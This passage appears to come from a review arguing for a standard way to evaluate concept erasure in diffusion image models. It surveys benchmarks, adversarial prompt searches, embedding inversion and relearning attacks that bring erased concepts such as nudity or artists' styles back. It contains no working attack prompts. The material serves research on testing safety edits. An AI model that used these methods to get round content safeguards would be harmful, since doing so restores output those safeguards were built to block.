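Subtypes are a bigger problem. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark built from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. It combines each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts, such as "small red metallic chair". After each of six methods was used to erase an object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the object still appeared in 23% to 34% of pictures from these prompts, compared with 93% for the unedited model. Some edited models no longer drew a bird when prompted with "a bird" but still drew one when the prompt specified a red bird.

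They then erased whole categories. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles more than 91% of the time with every method. In seven of the eleven categories, no method brought the rate below 80%.

Before testing, evaluators should write down which subtypes, synonyms and depictions count as the concept and which neighbouring concepts the model should keep. Without that list, a developer can dismiss a failure after the fact as outside the claim, or an evaluator can count something the developer never promised to erase. For example, a developer could fairly answer that erasing the word "vehicle" was never meant to erase every car, but then the claim should not be about vehicles.

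Indirect descriptions matter most for artists' styles. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) presents EraseEval, in which a language model writes prompts that evoke a concept without naming it, such as a swirling starry night for Van Gogh. EraseEval normally keeps only prompts that make the unedited model produce the concept. This is a good rule for any suite, because a prompt that didn't produce the concept before erasure can't show that erasure succeeded.

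A picture scores zero in EraseEval if two checks both find the concept. Otherwise, the score measures how closely the picture resembles the unedited model's, so it is not a failure rate. For the four styles tested, all 11 erasers scored above 0.92 on a similar caption-based score when prompts named the artist. On indirect prompts, ESD scored 0.178, and Receler, the best of the erasers that had not badly damaged their models, scored 0.415. Scores were higher for copyrighted characters and logos, between 0.425 and 0.688, perhaps because a specific character such as Pikachu is harder to evoke by accident.

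### Attacks from people without access

A claim that a model resists outside attackers needs tests with transferred prompts from several sources, and each source's prompts must first produce the concept on the unedited model. Ring-A-Bell's prompts do not always do this reliably. In HUB, they produced artists' styles in 33.9% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 63.8% for ordinary prompts. A low Ring-A-Bell rate for a style is therefore weak evidence that the edited model resists attack.

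The prompts should also come from models that resemble the erased one. *Concept Acupuncturist* tests with prompts generated by UnlearnDiffAtk, but acknowledges that these transfer poorly between diffusion models. A more demanding test would optimise prompts on several other erased models, including one made by applying the same erasure method to another copy of the base model. An outsider could make that model if the method and the base model are public.

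Outsiders can also use the images they get back to improve their prompts. To test this, evaluators could adapt EraseEval's procedure by having a language model propose prompts, checking which ones make the erased model produce the concept, and asking for variations on those. This search needs no gradients, so it would also work against a defence that makes them unreliable.

### Token searches and when to stop

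P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have nearly the same target, so a suite that runs both still needs a different kind of search, such as RECORD. Evaluators should also start some searches from the plain prompt and from the best transferred prompts, and keep the starting prompt if the search doesn't improve on it.

In tests by Tae and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk scored below the unattacked model for four of six erasers, and P4D did so for five. *UnHype* (2026), whose eraser uses a second network to generate the weight changes, reports success rates of 0.00% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 1.05% for Ring-A-Bell, on 95 prompts each. That difference is a single prompt, so it proves little by itself, but a white-box search that finds nothing where a transferred prompt succeeds should be run again with a larger budget.

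Komaei Koma and colleagues found a wider gap on the ESD model trained with their sampling method. Ring-A-Bell brought nudity back in 35.55% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 23.28%, although the two tests may have counted different items.

A search also needs a stopping rule, fixed before anyone sees the results. One option is to double the budget, such as the number of steps, restarts or tokens, until two doublings in a row each break less than 2% of the test items for the first time. The 2% threshold is a judgement, and a claim of removal would justify a stricter one.

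The RECORD results in *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) show how the rule would work for prompt length:

| Eraser and concept | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD, Van Gogh's style | 26.2% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| AdvUnlearn, church | 42.4% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| SPM, garbage truck | 69.0% | 72.0% | 66.4% |

The attack's success rate on ESD was still rising quickly at 64 tokens, so 64.0% is probably well below what a longer search would reach. The attack on AdvUnlearn had nearly levelled off for churches. The longer search did worse on SPM, so the evaluator should keep the successes from the shorter prompts and try another optimiser.

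### Word vectors, embeddings and non-text inputs

The suite should run embedding inversion with the ordinary objective first, then with one that includes the defence. It should also include the variations suggested for STEREO, such as learning several words together or going directly to the denoiser. If the eraser changed only one component, evaluators can restore the original component.

Non-text tests should include other samplers, added noise, half-finished pictures, inpainting and inverted starting noise. Evaluators should try several noise strengths, as Lu and colleagues did. If the model accepts pictures as input, the suite should test those too. In tests by Meng and colleagues, an image-based version of MMA-Diffusion succeeded against ESD in 96.0% of cases, but an input picture can itself contain the forbidden content.

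Every test that supplies part of the concept therefore needs a negative control. For Stable Diffusion, objects newer than the training data can serve.

### Relearning

A claim of removal needs to be tested with both fine-tuning on harmless data and retraining on pictures of the concept. The effort retraining takes should be compared with the effort of teaching a model something new.

Tae and colleagues specify that a CSR attacker doesn't need to know which eraser the developer used, so CSR can be a useful third test. Its result needs the same comparison. Evaluators should also rerun the prompt attacks after each kind of retraining.

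### One attack designed for the defence

One attack in the suite has to be designed for the specific defence, but the rest can be standard. Tramèr and colleagues describe a process that could be applied to erased models. They read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, studied the code, and wrote down their hypotheses. They then designed a loss, chose a way to optimise it, and revised both after each failed attempt.

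They published this process because earlier papers had usually shown only the attack that finally worked, so readers couldn't tell how its designers found it or what else they had tried. For erasure, a log of failed attempts matters even more when no attack succeeds, because "we tried for two weeks and failed" is hard to evaluate. A list of 12 attempts, with the reason for each and its loss curve, lets another researcher see, for example, that nobody tried starting far from the concept's name.

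Outsiders should preferably run this attack, since developers may be reluctant to break their own work and may overlook the same weaknesses they overlooked when designing it. The outsiders should then show the developers their results before publication. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

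Developers should hold out at least one further attack, using it neither for training nor for choosing settings. AdvUnlearn's main test would not qualify, because Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the defence by their scores on it.

Outsiders can't do any of this without the model, so developers should release the exact erased weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the concept is a private person's face, which Deng and colleagues' TRACER method might expose, a developer could instead give the weights to a few auditors under an agreement.

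### Damage to other concepts

A suite must measure what else the model lost, and FID is too coarse for this. In HUB, ESD's average FID was 14.5, close to the unedited model's 13.2. But when Moon and colleagues prompted for things closely related to each erased concept, ESD produced them in 26.0% of pictures, compared with 59.2% for the unedited model. The unedited model produced a banana 80% of the time when given the prompt "a photo of banana". Erasing Pikachu reduced this to 20% with ESD and 10% with Receler. MACE's example picture showed a banana of the wrong colour.

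Erasure can damage objects it was supposed to leave alone. Saha and colleagues prompted models for pictures of an erased object with some attribute and another object without it. When asked for a wooden bench and a bird, one model with benches erased drew a wooden bird. With AdvUnlearn, the attribute moved to the other object in 60% of pictures, compared with 35% for the unedited model.

Evaluators should report damage and attack results separately instead of combining them into one score. EraseEval multiplies four scores and takes the fourth root. ESD scores 0.178 on indirect prompts for styles, but its overall score is 0.641 because its other three scores are near 1. Readers can't tell from the overall score how often the style might return.

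### What to report

Another group should be able to repeat the evaluation and disagree with its conclusion. That requires:

- the exact claim, the threat model and the list of what counts as the concept;
- the base model, the erased weights, the code and the sampler settings;
- results for each test item under every attack, including the plain prompt, so that readers can compute the combined success rate;
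- the same results for the unedited model and the negative control;
- the number of seeds and tries, the search budget, the stopping rule and the curve of successes against budget;
- the detector, its threshold and classes, and its error rates on a human-labelled sample from each erased model;
- damage to neighbouring and unrelated concepts;
- which attacks the developers used in training or tuning, which they held out, and who ran the attack designed for the defence;
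- the failed attempts.

Reporting results for each item would prevent a confusion in *Dark Miner*. *Dark Miner* tests erasers with separate attacks and with an ensemble that keeps the best result from its component attacks. Against Ablating Concepts, the ensemble succeeded 76.0% of the time, while concept inversion, one of its components, succeeded 100% of the time. An ensemble can't do worse than one of its components on the same items, but this one was run on a different set of prompts. Its 28.0% success rate against Dark Miner's own eraser is therefore not comparable with the 27.7% for concept inversion, even though the two numbers look consistent.

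### Whether anyone has adopted such a standard

Several benchmarks cover parts of this suite. HUB covers ordinary use and damage well, but its only attack is Ring-A-Bell. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library and public leaderboard that run the same tests on twelve erasers. Its three attacks are Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D, so it doesn't test learned words, non-text inputs or retraining. The library can also save generated prompts for reuse, so users should check that it runs P4D afresh for each eraser.

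The U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge* (2025) invited developers to submit erasers to be scored on forgetting and retention, with extra tests on engineered and adversarial prompts. The paper on the challenge, *Genm*, combines erasure, retention and robustness in one score. *RUB* sets the most demanding standard of these benchmarks, requiring an unlearned model both to be indistinguishable from one retrained without the data and to resist varied attacks. It applies a general attack framework to classifiers and image generators.

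These benchmarks make comparisons fairer, which the field needs. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, 2025) found unreliable metrics and no effective evaluation framework, with existing methods especially weak on preservation and robustness. But HUB, eval-unlearn and the Genμ challenge don't include an attack designed for each defence, which a shared leaderboard can hardly provide. All of these benchmarks come from researchers or workshop organisers, not from regulators or standards bodies.

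### AdvUnlearn under the proposed standard

AdvUnlearn is a good test case because several groups have published results for it.

| Claim | Main published evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use | Nudity in 1.05% of cases with plain prompts; erased objects in about 25% of pictures from SEE's prompts | Survives as a large reduction, for English prompts |
| Outside attackers | Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 0% to 17% of cases for nudity; RECORD found typed prompts that restore other concepts | Fails for the released models |
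| Fixed weights | Concept inversion succeeded in 24% to 48% of cases across six concepts | Fails |
| Removal | The original denoiser is unchanged | Fails |

Zhang and colleagues' own figures settle the claim about fixed weights. Concept inversion succeeded least often for tench, at 24%, and reached 36% for churches and 44% for garbage trucks.

The claim about outside attackers depends on who has the model. Ring-A-Bell's rates for nudity range from zero in tests by Miksa and colleagues to almost 17% in tests by Yin and colleagues. But if a model has been released, one person with the weights can run RECORD and post the resulting prompts for anyone to use on a service that runs the same model. A company that trained its own AdvUnlearn model and kept it private might do better, but it would have to test whether prompts found on the public version also work on its own.

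That leaves ordinary use, where the evidence is also incomplete. One group found nudity in 38.4% of pictures from the plain prompt, but it used a different detector from the one behind the 1.05% figure, so people need to label some of the pictures to check both results. HUB did not include AdvUnlearn, and Fuchi and Takagi left it out because erasing one concept took more than five hours, so neither benchmark tested it on translations or indirect descriptions. In SEE, the model erased with AdvUnlearn drew the objects it was supposed to keep in only 55% of pictures, down from 92%.

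The published figures therefore support the claim that AdvUnlearn makes a chosen concept much rarer in pictures from English prompts, which is useful but far from removal, and that it noticeably degrades related concepts.

### Objections to the standard

Small research groups may struggle to run a full attack suite, since they may have only one graphics card and a few months. Testing one eraser on all 33 concepts with HUB's prompts would require 528,000 pictures, before any white-box search. Designing an attack for a specific defence also takes an expert weeks, and few outsiders will do that for an obscure method without pay. A standard this demanding could leave robustness claims to large companies and discourage people from publishing good ideas.

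Much of this burden depends on the claim, and no one has to claim removal. A group that claims only suppression in ordinary use can test a few concepts with paraphrases and translations. The EraseEval experiments, with 11 erasers and 18 concepts, cost about $30 in language model fees, not counting the computing for erasure and image generation. Relearning attacks can take minutes. This answers the objection only in part, because skilled outsiders remain scarce even when computing is cheap. Conferences could help by giving credit for careful attacks that fail, which are otherwise hard to publish.

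Even if a developer runs every attack in the table and they all fail, a critic can still say that a better optimiser or a longer search might have worked. The developer can never rule this out, and a single successful attack would refute the claim of removal. The standard may therefore seem to demand proof that no experiment can provide.

Stopping rules answer the practical part of this objection. A developer who fixes the budget in advance, publishes the curve and reaches the stopping point has met the standard. If someone later succeeds with a better attack, the claim changes, but the developer did nothing wrong. For removal, the objection is correct, so the developer should claim only "no surviving knowledge found".

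One objection to white-box tests is that they assume unrealistic attackers. Someone who wants forbidden pictures from Stable Diffusion can download the original model, so they have no reason to spend hours learning an embedding for an erased one. On this view, white-box tests penalise a defence for failing to stop people it could never have stopped, and a defence that deters ordinary users may rank below one that only does better against laboratory attacks.

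This objection is a good reason to make a narrower claim. A company that hosts a model and keeps its weights private may reasonably test only against outside attackers, and AdvUnlearn could have avoided much of the later criticism with more limited wording. White-box tests are still useful in practice. They efficiently find prompts that ordinary people can then copy, and they matter when a developer releases only the erased model, because there is then no original to download. They also have scientific value because they show what erasure does to a model, whoever the attackers are. But the objection holds where the original is public and the claim concerns only casual misuse.

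Once an attack suite becomes standard, developers will train against it. STEREO already trains against concept inversion, and Dark Miner repeatedly searches for embeddings that restore the concept, then trains the model to resist them. A future eraser could pass every published attack by learning to block those searches while the concept stays in the weights. The standard would then give false confidence, which may be worse than having no standard.

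Training against known attacks does some good, as STEREO's resistance to learned words shows. To test whether that resistance extends further, evaluators need the held-out attack and the one designed for the defence, both chosen after the developer has frozen the model. Verdicts can quickly become outdated. *SuMa* describes STEREO as successfully defending against all existing attacks, but TINA later brought nudity back in most cases, though some of that may be copying.

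Nobody can check held-out attacks while they stay secret, but once evaluators publish them, the next developer can train on them. Evaluators could publish each attack after scoring and replace it in the next round, but they would need a steady supply of new attacks and people willing to build them. A fixed list can't be both open to checking and unseen by developers, so every reported pass should give the date of the suite and name the attacks the developer had already seen.
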